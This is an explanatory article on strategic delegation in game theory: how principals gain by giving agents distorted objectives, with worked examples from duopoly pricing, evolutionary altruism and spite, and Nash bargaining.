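# Changing one's own preferences as a strategic commitment in delegation games

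## Why would anyone gain by acting on goals that are not their own?

Strategic delegation is the practice of leaving a decision to an agent whose aims differ from one's own, because other people will respond to those aims. A company might put a manager who hates losing customers in charge of its prices. A union might send a negotiator who would lose the post for accepting a low offer. An agent can also change its own aims. A person can work up an anger that will not go away on demand, and a machine could in principle rewrite its goal. Oddly, pursuing a different goal in these cases can serve the original interests better than pursuing them directly. Economists have studied the question since the 1950s, and computer scientists have more recently begun to study it for software agents.

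The economist Thomas Schelling gave the idea its classic form in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), where he argued that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". In his example, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who would like to pay $16,000. The seller knows the buyer would still gain at $19,000, so has little reason to believe him when he insists he will go no higher than $16,000. But suppose the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will pay no more than $16,000, agreeing to forfeit $5,000 if he does. A price of $17,000 would then cost him $22,000 in all, so he would walk away. A seller who sees this can accept $16,000 or keep the house. If the seller accepts, the buyer never pays the forfeit.

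Schelling then gives the buyer's part to an employee. A board of directors authorises an agent to pay at most $16,000 and cannot meet again for months. The board is the *principal*, the party whose interests are at stake, and the agent is its *delegate*. The board's *true payoff*, which is what it ultimately cares about and judges its choices by, still favours buying at $19,000 over not buying. The delegate's *adopted objective*, which is the goal somebody actually maximises in the negotiation, does not favour buying at that price. Both the bet and the instruction are *commitments*, meaning choices that bind later behaviour and that others can know about before they act.

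A principal can give a delegate rigid instructions, but can also choose a delegate who has incentives of their own. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) points out that an insurance company can threaten a lawsuit more effectively than a driver who settles a claim out of court, because the company has a reputation to protect in future accidents. He also mentions the use of thugs and sadists to collect extortion money, who make believable a threat that their employer might shrink from carrying out. He concludes that it can be rational to choose an irrational partner.

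*Delegation and the theory of the firm* (Vickers, 1985) starts from that passage and applies it to business. Firm B has a monopoly, and firm A is thinking of entering the market. A profits from entry only if B does not fight. Once A is in, B earns more by accommodating it than by fighting, so a B that maximises profit will accommodate, and A, foreseeing this, enters. But if B's managers would visibly rather fight than share the market, A stays out. B then earns its monopoly profit without a fight, which is more than it would earn under managers who cared only about profit.

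### The two-stage game

With a few terms from game theory, we can say exactly when such a choice benefits the player who makes it. A *game* has players, a set of strategies for each player, and a payoff to each player for every combination of strategies. A strategy can be a single move or a mixture, such as tossing a coin between two moves. A *best response* is the strategy that best serves a player's objective, given what the others do. In a *Nash equilibrium*, every player's strategy is a best response to everyone else's, so no player gains by changing strategy alone. John Nash proposed this in 1951 as a general solution for games, and Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, calls such an equilibrium a complete prediction.

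Choosing an objective adds an earlier stage to the game:

1. Each principal chooses the objective that its delegate will maximise.
2. Everyone learns which objectives the others have chosen.
3. The delegates play a Nash equilibrium of the game that those adopted objectives define.
4. Each principal scores the result by its true payoff.

Wolpert, Jamison and colleagues (2010), in *Strategic Choice of Preferences*, use this scheme to explain why people often fail to maximise their own material payoffs, even in one-off games with strangers. They call an adopted objective a "persona". In one example, the players, Row and Column, each have two moves. Row's payoff comes first in each cell.

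| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 0, 0 | 6, 1 |
| Down | 5, 5 | 4, 6 |

Column does better with Right whatever Row does. It gets 1 instead of 0 if Row plays Up, and 6 instead of 5 if Row plays Down. Row can work this out, and against Right it prefers Up, where it gets 6, to Down, where it gets 4. The only Nash equilibrium is therefore Up and Right, which gives Column 1.

Now suppose Column commits to choosing Left or Right with equal probability. Row's expected payoff is then 3 from Up and 4.5 from Down, so Row switches to Down, and Column's expected payoff rises from 1.0 to 5.5.

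All of that gain comes from Row's switch from Up to Down. If Row had stayed with Up, random play would have lowered Column's payoff from 1 to 0.5, because Column would have landed on the cell worth nothing half the time. Row's switch raises that payoff from 0.5 to 5.5. Random play is still not Column's best choice after Row switches, since Column could get 6 against Down by always playing Right. Row ends up worse off, with 4.5 instead of 6.

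Column could also gain from commitments other than the coin. If Column plays Right with probability *p*, Up gives Row 6*p* and Down gives 5 − *p*, so Row prefers Down whenever *p* is below 5/7. Committing to Left would give Column 5, and playing Right just under five times in seven would give it about 5.7. Wolpert and colleagues chose random play because they wanted to model limited rationality. In their model, a player picks each move with a probability proportional to e^(λE), where E is the move's expected payoff and λ measures how sharply the player responds to payoffs. At λ = 0 the player ignores payoffs, and as λ grows, play approaches a best response. In this game Column's ideal λ is just below 0.92, at which it favours the better move but often plays the other one.

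The same accounting applies to software agents. Kolumbus and Nisan (2021), in *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent*, study people who each enter private figures into a learning program that plays a repeated game for them. In one case, two firms decide how much to produce, the market price is 1 minus their total output, and each firm has a true cost of 1/2 per unit. If both firms report their true costs, each earns 1/36. If one of them instead reports a cost of 3/8, it earns 1/32. Its program then produces 1/4 of a unit instead of 1/6, which would lower the firm's earnings to 1/48 if the rival's output stayed the same. But the rival's program cuts its output from 1/6 to 1/8, which raises the price enough to more than make up the loss.

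When both sides can choose objectives, the opening stage becomes an ordinary game in its own right, with objectives for moves. Wolpert and colleagues illustrate this with a larger game, four moves a side, in which each player can be either rational or "anti-rational", meaning that it tries to minimise its own payoff. Solving the game for each pairing gives these true payoffs, again with Row's first:

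| | Column anti-rational | Column rational |
|---|---|---|
| Row anti-rational | 4, 4 | 3, 2 |
| Row rational | 2, 3 | 1, 1 |

Each player does better by being anti-rational, whatever the other chooses, and both get 4, whereas two rational players would each get 1. The example is deliberately extreme. In some other games, mutual self-destructiveness is just as compelling a choice, but the outcome is inefficient.

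### Who chooses, how fast, and what binds

Hiring a delegate, changing one's own preferences and the natural selection of preferences all fit this structure. In each, one process sets the objective, another chooses actions to pursue it, and the objective's success is measured by the true payoffs that result.

A principal who hires a delegate makes that choice deliberately, usually shortly before play. Schelling analyzes a small example in which Column moves first and Row second. The number in brackets is the payoff to a bystander, who makes no choices.

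| | Column plays I | Column plays II |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays i | 5, 3 (2) | 0, 2 (1) |
| Row plays ii | 0, 4 (1) | 1, 5 (0) |

If Row keeps its move, it will answer I with i and II with ii, so Column plays II and gets 5, leaving Row with 1. Suppose Row instead irreversibly hands its move to the bystander, who prefers i whatever Column plays. Column now gets 3 from I and only 2 from II, so it plays I, and Row gets 5. Even if Row had to pay the bystander's 2 out of its 5, it would keep 3, still more than 1.

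A delegate may be held to its objective by a contract, by distance, or by its own character. *Game Manipulators* (Ramírez, Kolumbus and colleagues, 2023) specifies that for a contract to bind, nobody can be able to revoke the offer, and its terms must take effect once the conditions arise. A deposit with a notary can secure this, and so can a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that carries out its terms automatically. A programmed agent may be bound just because its owner cannot step in. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) reviews experiments in which people bargained more fairly through such agents, and attributes the effect to people being unable to change course mid-game, when emotions might have swayed them.

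In *self-modification*, an agent changes its own objective, so the principal and the delegate are earlier and later versions of the same agent. People rarely do this consciously. Wolpert and colleagues suggest that over a lifetime a person learns which moods work well in which situations, and that a mood, once adopted, takes time and effort to discard. They point to the ultimatum game, in which a proposer offers a way to split a sum of money and a responder either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Responders reject low offers far more often when they must answer quickly than when they have time to cool down. This is consistent with an objective that is hard to change for a while, but it doesn't prove that anyone adopted the mood for strategic reasons.

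A machine that could edit its own goals could change them without a lifetime of practice, but it would normally have a strong reason to leave them alone, since a later self with different goals would not pursue its present ones. Other agents complicate this. Haggstrom (2020) describes a paper he wrote with the economist James Miller and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy about an artificial general intelligence that modifies its own utility function when other agents are present.

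Natural selection, finally, involves no chooser at all: over generations, preferences spread if the behaviour they produce earns their carriers high true payoffs.

### A formal definition

*Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) defines a *delegation game* as a triple D = (S, u, û), with one agent for each principal. S is the set of all combinations of strategies open to the agents. The functions u give the agents' payoffs from each combination, and the functions û give the principals'. The agents play the agent game, (S, u), and the principals take no actions of their own. The principal game, (S, û), represents what the agents' play is worth to the principals.

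Sourbut and colleagues use a running example of two self-driving cars, each choosing between a motorway and a beachfront road. A car alone on its road scores 6 on the motorway or 2 on the beachfront. If both take the same road, each scores 3 on the motorway or 0 on the beachfront. Each car does better on the motorway whatever the other does, so both take it and score 3, although splitting up would have given them an average of 4. A passenger may also have wanted the beachfront view. Sourbut and colleagues treat a gap between u and û as a problem of control that designers should measure and reduce, and they set aside how principals might respond to one another's choice of agents.

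Strategic delegation begins where they leave off, with principals who open the gap on purpose. Fershtman, Judd and Kalai (1991), in *Observable Contracts*, had already used the name "delegation game" for the version in which players choose their agents' contracts and everyone knows the terms. In the notation above, each principal *i* first picks uᵢ, and the agents then play an equilibrium σ(u) of the game (S, u). Acting on a borrowed objective uᵢ pays if

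ûᵢ(σ(uᵢ, u₋ᵢ)) > ûᵢ(σ(ûᵢ, u₋ᵢ)),

where u₋ᵢ stands for everyone else's adopted objectives. True payoffs do the scoring on both sides of the inequality, and only the equilibrium differs. If an agent game has several equilibria, the theory also needs a rule for picking one, and the answer can depend on the rule.

### Three conditions

Adopting another objective helps a player only if the player is bound to act on it. In the random-play example, Column would always rather play Right when it is time to move. If Column could drop its persona then, Row would expect Right and play Up, and Column would get a payoff of 1 again. Wolpert and colleagues argue more generally that if players could announce one objective and act on another, they would end up at the equilibrium of their true payoffs. Schelling's house buyer has a similar problem, because the bet is binding only to the extent that the third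 party is hard to reach or unwilling to deal. Otherwise, the seller can offer the third party a modest sum to cancel the bet, and threaten to sell at $16,000 and leave the third party with nothing if it refuses.

The other side must also see the objective before it acts. If Column committed to random play without Row's knowledge, Row would play Up and Column would average 0.5, less than if it had never committed. Schelling says that a commitment the other party cannot see and understand needlessly gives up flexibility. It is harder to say what a hidden or faked objective can still achieve, because the other side may guess the real one.

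Lastly, the other side must still be able to adjust. If Row has already bound itself to Up, Column's random play again earns 0.5, and Column does better to take its 1. Schelling borrows the phrase "last clear chance" from accident law to describe the aim of a commitment, which is to leave the other party with the final opportunity to avoid a bad outcome. The buyer's bet does not help against a seller already committed to $19,000. If the two bargain by letter and each signs a binding final offer before the other's arrives, both may be tied to incompatible prices for a house that both wanted to trade.

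## When does a tougher objective pay, and when does a gentler one?

A distorted objective benefits a player through the other side's reaction, so whether the player should be tougher or kinder depends on the direction of that reaction. A player with a *hawkish objective* claims more, or cares less about the other side, than it would under its true payoff. A *prosocial objective* gives positive weight to the other players' payoffs. Either can raise the true payoff of the player who adopts it, though usually not in the same game.

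### The slope rule

Suppose that players i and j each choose a number, such as an output, a price or an amount of effort. Call these actions xᵢ and xⱼ, and the true payoffs ûᵢ and ûⱼ, as before. Player i then adopts the objective

uᵢ = ûᵢ + wûⱼ,

where w is the weight it puts on j's payoff. A positive w is prosocial and a negative w is spiteful. At w = 0, player i simply pursues its true payoff. Player j sees w before acting.

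A small change in w alters i's own action, and it also alters j's, because j responds. But at w = 0 player i is already choosing the action that suits it best, so a slight movement of xᵢ costs it almost nothing, much as one step from the top of a smooth hill loses almost no height. Only the effect that runs through j remains:

dûᵢ/dw = (∂ûᵢ/∂xⱼ) × Rⱼ′ × (dxᵢ/dw).

From left to right, the factors are the effect of j's action on i's payoff, the slope of j's best response (how much xⱼ changes when xᵢ rises by one unit), and the effect of the new weight on i's action.

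The last factor is positive if i's action helps j and negative if it hurts j, because caring about j makes i do more of a helpful action and less of a harmful one. This assumes a stable equilibrium, in which a small change by one player does not set off ever larger reactions. When both players' actions help each other, or both hurt each other, the outer two factors have the same sign, so the whole product has the same sign as the slope of j's best response.

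Economists call actions *strategic substitutes* when more of one player's action makes the other want to do less of theirs (a negative slope), and *strategic complements* when it makes the other want to do more (a positive slope). A player therefore gains from a little spite under substitutes and from a little kindness under complements.

The rule reverses if the players affect each other in opposite directions. For example, a shopkeeper who displays more stock helps thieves, while thieves hurt the shopkeeper. If thieves come more often when there is more to take, their best response slopes upwards, yet the shopkeeper gains by being spiteful, because hating thieves enough to display less than would otherwise be profitable attracts fewer of them.

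If any factor is zero, a small distortion achieves nothing. In a game of pure conflict, j is already doing the worst it can to i, so a slight change in j's action has no first-order effect on i. The same holds if the players' interests coincide, since j is already doing the best it can for i. In *What to Maximize if You Must*, however, Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel show that in almost every game, and for almost every family of distortions, some degree of distortion benefits the player who adopts it.

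Lecouteux (2017), in *Micro-microfoundations*, works out how large the weight should be. A player who could move first, knowing that j would respond, would adjust xᵢ until ∂ûᵢ/∂xᵢ + (∂ûᵢ/∂xⱼ)Rⱼ′ = 0. A delegate who cares about j stops instead where ∂ûᵢ/∂xᵢ + w(∂ûⱼ/∂xᵢ) = 0. These conditions pick out the same action if

w = (∂ûᵢ/∂xⱼ ÷ ∂ûⱼ/∂xᵢ) × Rⱼ′.

With that weight, the delegate moves at the same time as everyone else but gets its principal what a first mover would get.

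### Firms that choose quantities

Suppose two firms sell the same product. The price is 100 minus their total output, and each unit costs 40 to make. If firm 2 produces q₂, firm 1's most profitable output is 30 − q₂/2, so each extra unit from one firm lowers the other's most profitable output by half a unit. This makes quantities strategic substitutes. Each firm's output also hurts the other by lowering the price, so the rule implies that a tougher objective is better.

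If both managers maximise profit, each firm produces 20, the price is 60 and each earns 400. If firm 1's owner makes its manager slightly more aggressive, so that the manager acts as if a unit cost 39 instead of 40, firm 1's output rises to about 20.67. This would reduce firm 1's profit by only 0.44 if firm 2 kept producing 20. But firm 2 cuts its output by a third of a unit, which makes the price higher than it would otherwise be and adds about 6.9 to firm 1's profit.

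A larger distortion brings a larger gain, up to a point. If firm 1's manager acts as if a unit cost 28, firm 1 produces 28 and firm 2 produces 16. The price falls to 56, firm 1 earns 448 and firm 2 earns 256. If only firm 1 distorts its manager's objective, it earns the most, 450, when the manager acts as if a unit cost 25. At lower perceived costs, the extra output depresses the price too much, and at a perceived cost of 10 the firm is back to earning 400.

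Firm 2's owner can do the same. If both managers act as if a unit cost 28, each firm produces 24 units, the price is 52 and each firm earns 288.

| | Firm 2's manager maximises profit | Firm 2's manager is aggressive |
|---|---|---|
| Firm 1's manager maximises profit | 400, 400 | 256, 448 |
| Firm 1's manager is aggressive | 448, 256 | 288, 288 |

The owners face a *prisoner's dilemma*, because each earns more with an aggressive manager whatever the other does, but both earn less if they both have one than if neither does.

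The figure of 28 comes from Fershtman and Judd (1987), *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, in which each owner pays a manager according to a weighted mix of profit and sales revenue. Rewarding revenue leads the manager to give costs less than their full weight. In this market's equilibrium, each owner puts a weight of 0.7 on profit and 0.3 on revenue, so the manager treats a cost of 40 as 28. More generally, Fershtman and Judd prove that when two firms compete in quantities with linear demand and known costs, and both stay in business, both owners reward sales as well as profit.

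*Delegation and the theory of the firm*, published two years earlier, models a manager whose reward depends on output as well as profit. A bonus of 12 per unit would have the same effect here as the sales incentive, because the manager would again treat a cost of 40 as if it were 28.

Owners distort their managers' incentives less as the number of firms grows, because each firm's output then has less effect on the others. With ten firms in this market, owners would have their managers treat a unit cost of 40 as about 34.7, and with a hundred firms as about 39.4. A monopolist has no rival to influence, so it also wants a manager who maximises profit. Fershtman and Judd conclude that owners distort incentives for strategic reasons only in markets with a few competitors. Owners also distort incentives less if they must write contracts before they know production costs and the firms' costs vary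 independently, because a weight that suits one pair of costs will be wrong for another.

### Firms that choose prices

Suppose instead that the firms sell similar but not identical products and compete by setting prices. Each firm sells 84 minus its own price plus half its rival's price, and production costs nothing. If firm 2 charges p₂, firm 1's most profitable price is 42 + p₂/4. Prices are strategic complements because each firm's most profitable price rises with its rival's. A higher price also helps the rival, which gains customers. Under the rule, a gentler objective is therefore the better choice here.

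Two profit-maximising managers each charge 56, and each firm earns 3,136. Suppose firm 1's owner tells its manager to count a third of firm 2's profit alongside firm 1's own. The manager now charges about 61.1, because some of the customers who leave will go to firm 2, and the manager counts a third of the profit firm 2 makes from them. If firm 2 kept its price at 56, firm 1's profit would fall to 3,110. But firm 2 raises its price to about 57.3, which brings some of the customers back and lifts firm 1's profit to 3,149.

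| | Firm 2's manager maximises profit | Firm 2's manager is gentle |
|---|---|---|
| Firm 1's manager maximises profit | 3,136, 3,136 | 3,280, 3,149 |
| Firm 1's manager is gentle | 3,149, 3,280 | 3,308, 3,308 |

Each owner again has the same best choice whatever the other does, but this time it is a gentle manager, and both firms gain when both owners choose one. Two gentle managers charge 63 each. If only one firm softens, it gains 13 and its rival gains 144. Each owner would therefore prefer the other to soften first, but still does better by softening than by waiting.

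A weight of one third is also the equilibrium when owners can choose any weight. In a symmetric game, the best weight equals the slope of the rival's best response, and the gentle manager's best response, 42 + p₂/3, has a slope of 1/3. Softening one manager makes that manager respond more to the other firm's price, which gives the other owner more reason to soften.

Fershtman and Judd prove the corresponding result for their contracts when demand is linear and products are differentiated. Owners who compete on price put a weight of more than one on profit and a negative weight on sales, so managers act as if costs were higher than they are and set higher prices than profit-maximising managers would. Sklivas (1987) reached the same conclusions in the same year in *The Strategic Choice of Managerial Incentives*. Compared with firms run by profit-maximising managers, firms behave more like perfect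 competitors when they compete in quantities and more as if they were colluding when they compete in prices.

### How much depends on the contract

An owner in the quantity game could avoid the prisoner's dilemma by ordering the manager to produce 20 instead of offering incentives. A manager under orders does not react to the other firm's output, so the slope of that manager's best response is zero and the other owner gains nothing by being aggressive. The other owner's best reply is to order 20 as well, and both firms earn 400. Fershtman and Judd accept that this is an equilibrium if owners can write such contracts and know what demand will be, and that owners would probably prefer it.

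They answer that owners usually don't know what demand will be, so an owner who fixes output in advance loses the benefit of a manager who can observe demand and adapt to it. But a manager who can adapt to demand can also adapt to the other manager, which makes him or her worth manipulating. The objection is weaker under price competition, because incentive contracts then earn both firms more than fixed prices would.

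Between a fixed order and a sales bonus lie contracts that leave a manager partly open to influence. Ritz (2005), in *Strategic incentives for market share*, points out that a contract can make a manager harder for rivals to manipulate as well as more aggressive. He studies managers whose pay depends on profit and market share, and finds that they compete less fiercely than managers with sales incentives, although the firms remain in a prisoner's dilemma. Applying several kinds of contract to the same market, with both owners using the same kind, gives a simple pattern:

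| The manager's instructions | Slope of best response | Output per firm | Profit per firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Produce a fixed amount | 0 | 20 | 400 |
| Maximise profit minus a third of the rival's profit | −0.33 | 22.5 | 337.5 |
| Maximise profit plus a reward for market share | −0.41 | 23.2 | 315 |
| Maximise profit plus a reward for sales | −0.50 | 24 | 288 |

The less each manager reacts to the other, the less an owner gains from making its manager more aggressive, and the less profit the two firms lose when both owners do so. In this market, spite towards a rival lowers both firms' profits less than a fondness for sales does, even though it sounds like the harsher motive. At the extreme, a manager who puts a weight of −1 on the rival's profit produces 30 whatever the rival does.

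Miller and Pazgal (2001) extend the argument about contracts in *The equivalence of price and quantity competition with delegation*. In their model, owners reward managers for a combination of their own firm's profit and the rival's. The price example above is a scaled-up version of theirs. They then ask what would happen if firms with the same products and customers chose quantities instead of prices.

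Without delegation, prices depend heavily on whether firms compete by setting prices or quantities. A firm that expects its rival to hold its price fixed can win many customers with a small price cut. If the rival will instead sell a fixed quantity, the same cut wins fewer, because the rival's price will fall too. With profit-maximising managers, the price is therefore 56 when firms set prices and 67.2 when they set quantities. Delegation removes this difference. Owners of price-setting firms choose a weight of +1/3 on the rival's profit, owners of quantity-setting firms choose −1/5, and in both cases the price is 63 and the firms earn about 3,308.

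Miller and Pazgal prove that with linear demand and constant unit costs, price-setting and quantity-setting always lead to the same outcome under this kind of contract. They show that this also holds in more general markets if owners can induce the same range of behaviour from a price-setting manager as from a quantity-setting one. Each owner in effect chooses a point on the schedule of outcomes that the rival manager's behaviour allows, so if both kinds of competition offer the same schedules, they have the same equilibrium. The outcomes don't quite match under contracts with less scope. If owners could only add a charge or a bonus for each unit sold, the price would settle at about 61.1 under price-setting and 61.9 under quantity-setting.

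The slope rule still holds under this result, since owners choose gentler objectives under price-setting and tougher ones under quantity-setting. But the result changes how the two kinds of competition compare. Delegation raises profits from 3,136 under price-setting and lowers them from 3,387 under quantity-setting, so whether it helps the firms depends on how they would have competed without it.

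The theorem also covers a mixed market, where one firm sets a price and the other a quantity. Each owner's choice then depends on what the *rival* sets. The price-setting firm's owner wants a tough manager because the rival fixes its quantity, and the quantity-setting firm's owner wants a gentle one because the rival fixes its price.

### Altruism and spite

Biologists and economists have found the same pattern in models with no owners or contracts. In *Is altruism evolutionarily stable?*, Bester and Güth (1994) let people differ in how much they care about one another and compare how well they do. A preference is *evolutionarily stable* if, once nearly everyone has it, people with a different preference do not do better. Bester and Güth find that whether evolution favours altruism or self-interest depends on whether people's actions are strategic complements or substitutes.

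Their model is a close relative of the two duopolies. A player who chooses x against a partner who chooses y gets a true payoff of

x(m + ky − x),

where k measures how much the partner's action matters. Setting k = −1 and m = 60 gives the quantity game, and k = 1/2 with m = 84 gives the price game. A player who puts weight w on the partner's payoff has a best response with slope k(1 + w)/2. In a symmetric equilibrium the best weight equals that slope, so

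w = k/(2 − k).

Natural selection leads to a weight of −1/3 in the quantity game and +1/3 in the price game, the same weights that the owners chose.

Bester and Güth were looking for altruism and did not consider negative weights. Possajennikov allows them in *On Evolutionary Stability of Spiteful Preferences* and finds that spite is stable for a large set of payoffs in a quadratic model. He also shows that preferences partly determine whether actions are substitutes or complements. In the formula for the slope, 1 + w is negative when w falls below −1, so the slope changes sign and a producer this spiteful would respond to a rival's extra output by producing more.

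A player should therefore consider how the other side will respond under its adopted objective, which may differ from how it would respond under its true payoff. Lecouteux notes that even if the original game has complements, all players could in theory be stuck with hostile preferences, each hostile only because the others are, though he thinks this outcome is unlikely. For symmetric games in which no single opponent matters too much, he proves that complements in the original payoffs lead to positive weights and substitutes to negative ones.

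In Lecouteux's own example, two people contribute to something they both enjoy. A total contribution of y is worth 30y − y² to each of them, and contributing x costs the contributor x²/2. Contributions are substitutes, because the more one person gives, the less the other needs to give. If both care only about themselves, each gives 6 and gets a payoff of 198. If one of them is spiteful, visibly putting a weight of −1/2 on the other's payoff, that person gives 3.75 and the other makes up part of the shortfall by giving 7.5. The spiteful person then gets about 204 and the other about 183. If both are spiteful, each gives 5 and gets 187.5. Lecouteux compares the tactic to blackmail, because each threatens to do less so that the other will have to do more.

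Cheikbossian and Peña (2026), in *Evolutionary branching of social preferences in a public good provision game*, vary how easily one person's effort can replace another's. They simulate populations in which people meet in pairs and those with higher payoffs are more likely to pass on their preferences. The population settles on a weight of about +0.17 when efforts depend on each other strongly enough, and on −0.25 when one person's effort more easily replaces the other's. The weights are closer to zero in larger groups, for the same reason that owners distort less in markets with many firms.

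Since the rule depends on the structure of the game, a third party who can change that structure can also change which preferences are advantageous. Lecouteux applies this to climate agreements. Under a fixed tax on each country's emissions, the emissions remain substitutes. If one country commits to polluting more, the other has reason to pollute less, so a tough stance is still advantageous. He prefers a trade sanction that the country with the laxer rules pays to the other, in proportion to the difference between their rules. In his model, the right rate turns the countries' outputs into complements. It also makes each country indifferent to small changes in the other's output at the jointly best outcome. This makes the first factor in the slope rule zero, so a country gains nothing there by taking a tough stance.

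### Who else gains or loses

In these models, "prosocial" means kind to the other players, who may be a firm's competitors. Customers don't choose an objective in either duopoly, but the outcome affects them. A standard measure of their gain is *consumer surplus*, the difference between the most they are willing to pay and what they actually pay.

| | Price | Both firms' profits together | Consumer surplus | Total |
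|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity game, profit-maximising managers | 60 | 800 | 800 | 1,600 |
| Quantity game, aggressive managers | 52 | 576 | 1,152 | 1,728 |
| Price game, profit-maximising managers | 56 | 6,272 | 6,272 | 12,544 |
| Price game, gentle managers | 63 | 6,615 | 5,513 | 12,128 |

In the quantity game, the owners' prisoner's dilemma benefits customers, who gain 352, more than the 224 that the firms lose. Fershtman and Judd find a further benefit when one firm is more efficient than the other, because aggressive managers shift production towards the firm with lower costs. If firm 2's unit cost were 50 instead of 40, firm 1 would make 64 per cent of total output under profit-maximising managers and 73 per cent under the managers the owners would choose.

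Gentle managers have the opposite effect. In the price game, the firms gain 343 and their customers lose about 760. A cartel that set both prices to maximise joint profit would charge 84, so the managers' consideration for each other raises prices a quarter of the way to that level without any agreement between the firms.

However, aggression doesn't always benefit third parties. The contribution game has no customers who could gain from it, and spite only leaves both people with less of something they wanted. In the climate model, a country's tough stance also means more pollution for everyone.

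Competition authorities might object to a contract that openly rewarded a manager for a rival's profits, and Fershtman and Judd suggest it could be illegal because it so clearly helps firms collude. But an owner can give a manager a gentler objective without mentioning the rival. In the price game, if each owner charged its manager about 7.6 for every unit sold, both prices would rise from 56 to about 61, and the contracts would look like ordinary internal accounting.

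## Does toughness win a larger share in bargaining, or cause breakdown?

In the market games above, a tougher objective shifted a price or an output slightly. In bargaining, toughness can also prevent a deal, because both sides may hold out. A principal who sends a tough bargainer is gambling that the other side will concede before negotiations break down. Whether that is a good gamble depends on what causes breakdown, so it helps to begin with a theory in which breakdown never occurs.

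### When agreement is certain

In 1950 John Nash proposed a formula for how two people would divide a gain that they can only have by agreeing. It uses each person's *utility function*, which assigns numbers to outcomes so that the person always prefers the gamble with the higher average number. If u₁ and u₂ are the utilities from an agreement, and d₁ and d₂ the utilities from having none, the *Nash bargaining solution* is the agreement that maximises the product of the two gains:

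(u₁ − d₁)(u₂ − d₂).

Nash showed that the product formula is the only one that meets four conditions, which Kıbrıs (2008) sets out in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*. No other agreement may make one side better off without hurting the other. If the two sides are in identical positions, they must do equally well. Changing the units of either side's utility must not affect the outcome, and neither must removing options that the two sides would not have chosen anyway.

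Suppose the two are dividing a pie, and a share x is worth x^a₁ to player 1, while the remaining 1 − x is worth (1 − x)^a₂ to player 2. The exponent a captures a player's attitude to risk. A player with a = 1 is *risk-neutral*, and finds a sure half of the pie exactly as good as a coin toss for all of it. A player with a = 1/2 is *risk-averse*, and would accept a sure quarter instead of the coin toss. The product of the utilities is greatest when player 1's share is

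a₁/(a₁ + a₂),

so a player with an exponent of 1/2 gets only a third of the pie from a player with an exponent of 1.

The bolder player gets more because that player would risk more for a slightly larger share. At an equal split, a risk-neutral player would accept a 2 per cent chance of losing the whole deal in exchange for another 1 per cent of the pie, while a player with a = 1/2 would accept only a 1 per cent chance. The Nash solution is the division at which both are equally willing to take such risks, so the bolder player must have a larger share, and therefore more to lose. These risks are hypothetical. As Rasmusen (2020) points out in *Back to Bargaining Basics*, deals never break down in Nash's theory, and the larger share comes entirely from the shape of the utility function.

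A principal would therefore like a delegate who seems comfortable with risk. Kıbrıs gives the example of a country negotiating to join the European Union. The two sides must agree on the country's tariff on imports from the EU, on a scale from 0 to 1. The country wants a high tariff and the EU wants a low one.

| | EU appears risk-neutral | EU appears risk-averse |
|---|---|---|
| Country appears risk-neutral | 0.50 | 0.67 |
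| Country appears risk-averse | 0.33 | 0.50 |

Each side does better by appearing risk-neutral, whatever the other does. Exaggerating the stakes achieves nothing. If the EU claimed that every point of tariff mattered twice as much to it, the tariff would stay the same, because the formula's result doesn't depend on the units used to measure utility.

Crawford and Varian (1979), in *Distortion of preferences and the Nash theory of bargaining*, showed that two people dividing a single good split it equally if they can claim only *concave* utility functions, which are those of people who do not like gambling. In the example with exponents, this restriction means that a cannot exceed 1, and each side's best choice is a = 1 regardless of the other's. Their mutual distortion wastes none of the good.

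Distorting preferences can still change who gets what. Gómez (2003), in *Bargaining and Incentive Compatibility*, considers a risk-averse party who would get a third under truthful bargaining but gets half when both parties can distort their preferences. The other party is already risk-neutral and can't pretend to be less risk-averse, so only the risk-averse party benefits.

When people bargain over several goods, they can also misstate which ones they want, and no single claim is best against everything the other side might do. Suppose each person starts with half of every good and they trade at market prices, with neither allowed to plan on buying more of a good than exists. In *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem*, Sobel (1981) proved that any division they could reach this way, given their true preferences, is also an equilibrium outcome of the game in which they can misstate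 their preferences. The result covers Nash's formula and several others.

This agreement on an equal split depends heavily on the ceiling at a = 1. Gómez sees no reason why people who are willing to misstate their preferences would stop at claiming to be risk-neutral. If they can also claim to be risk-loving, each party's best claim depends on the other's, and the equal split is only one of many equilibria. In his example, the risk-averse party could get anywhere from a quarter to half of the pie, and a party who can credibly commit first can choose among these divisions. The two parties' claims may also be too extreme to reconcile, in which case Gómez assumes that a coin toss decides who gets everything.

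### When claims can clash

A delegate can also bargain as if walking away were more attractive than it is. Suppose two risk-neutral delegates are dividing $100, and their principals get nothing without a deal. Delegate 1 values walking away at r₁ and delegate 2 at r₂. The Nash solution gives each delegate this *reservation value* plus half of what remains, so delegate 1 gets

r₁ + (100 − r₁ − r₂)/2.

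When two delegates divide $100, each extra dollar of reservation value gets a delegate another 50 cents, as long as they reach a deal. A delegate who values walking away at $40 gets $70 if the other values it at nothing. If both value it at $40, each gets $50. If both value it at $60, there is no deal, although any division would have been better for both principals than none.

Toughness has no downside until the reservation values add up to $100, so each principal wants to go right up to that limit. Principal 1's best choice is $70 if delegate 2's reservation value is $30, and $20 if it is $80. Any pair of values that adds up to exactly $100 is therefore an equilibrium. Two principals who choose at the same time have no obvious way to settle on the same equilibrium.

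The *Nash demand game* has the same difficulty in a simpler form. Each side demands an amount and gets it if the two demands add up to no more than the whole. Otherwise both get nothing. Rasmusen notes that in some equilibria the demands add up to exactly the whole, but in others both sides choose at random, for example between $30 and $70. In that example, each side must demand $70 with probability 4/7 to make the other indifferent between the two demands. Both sides then demand $70 and get nothing about a third of the time, and each averages only $30.

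Ellingsen (1997) asks in *The Evolution of Bargaining Behavior* which kind of bargainer would come to dominate a population if more successful behaviour spread. Obstinate agents demand the same amount whoever they face, while sophisticated agents adapt to what they expect the opponent to do. The agents may recognise one another's strategies. Adapting rewards greedy opponents, since an agent who adapts to a demand for 80 per cent must settle for 20. If the size of the pie is certain, evolution favours obstinate agents who insist on at least half. When everyone insists on half, a greedier newcomer gets no deals, and the only outcome is an equal split.

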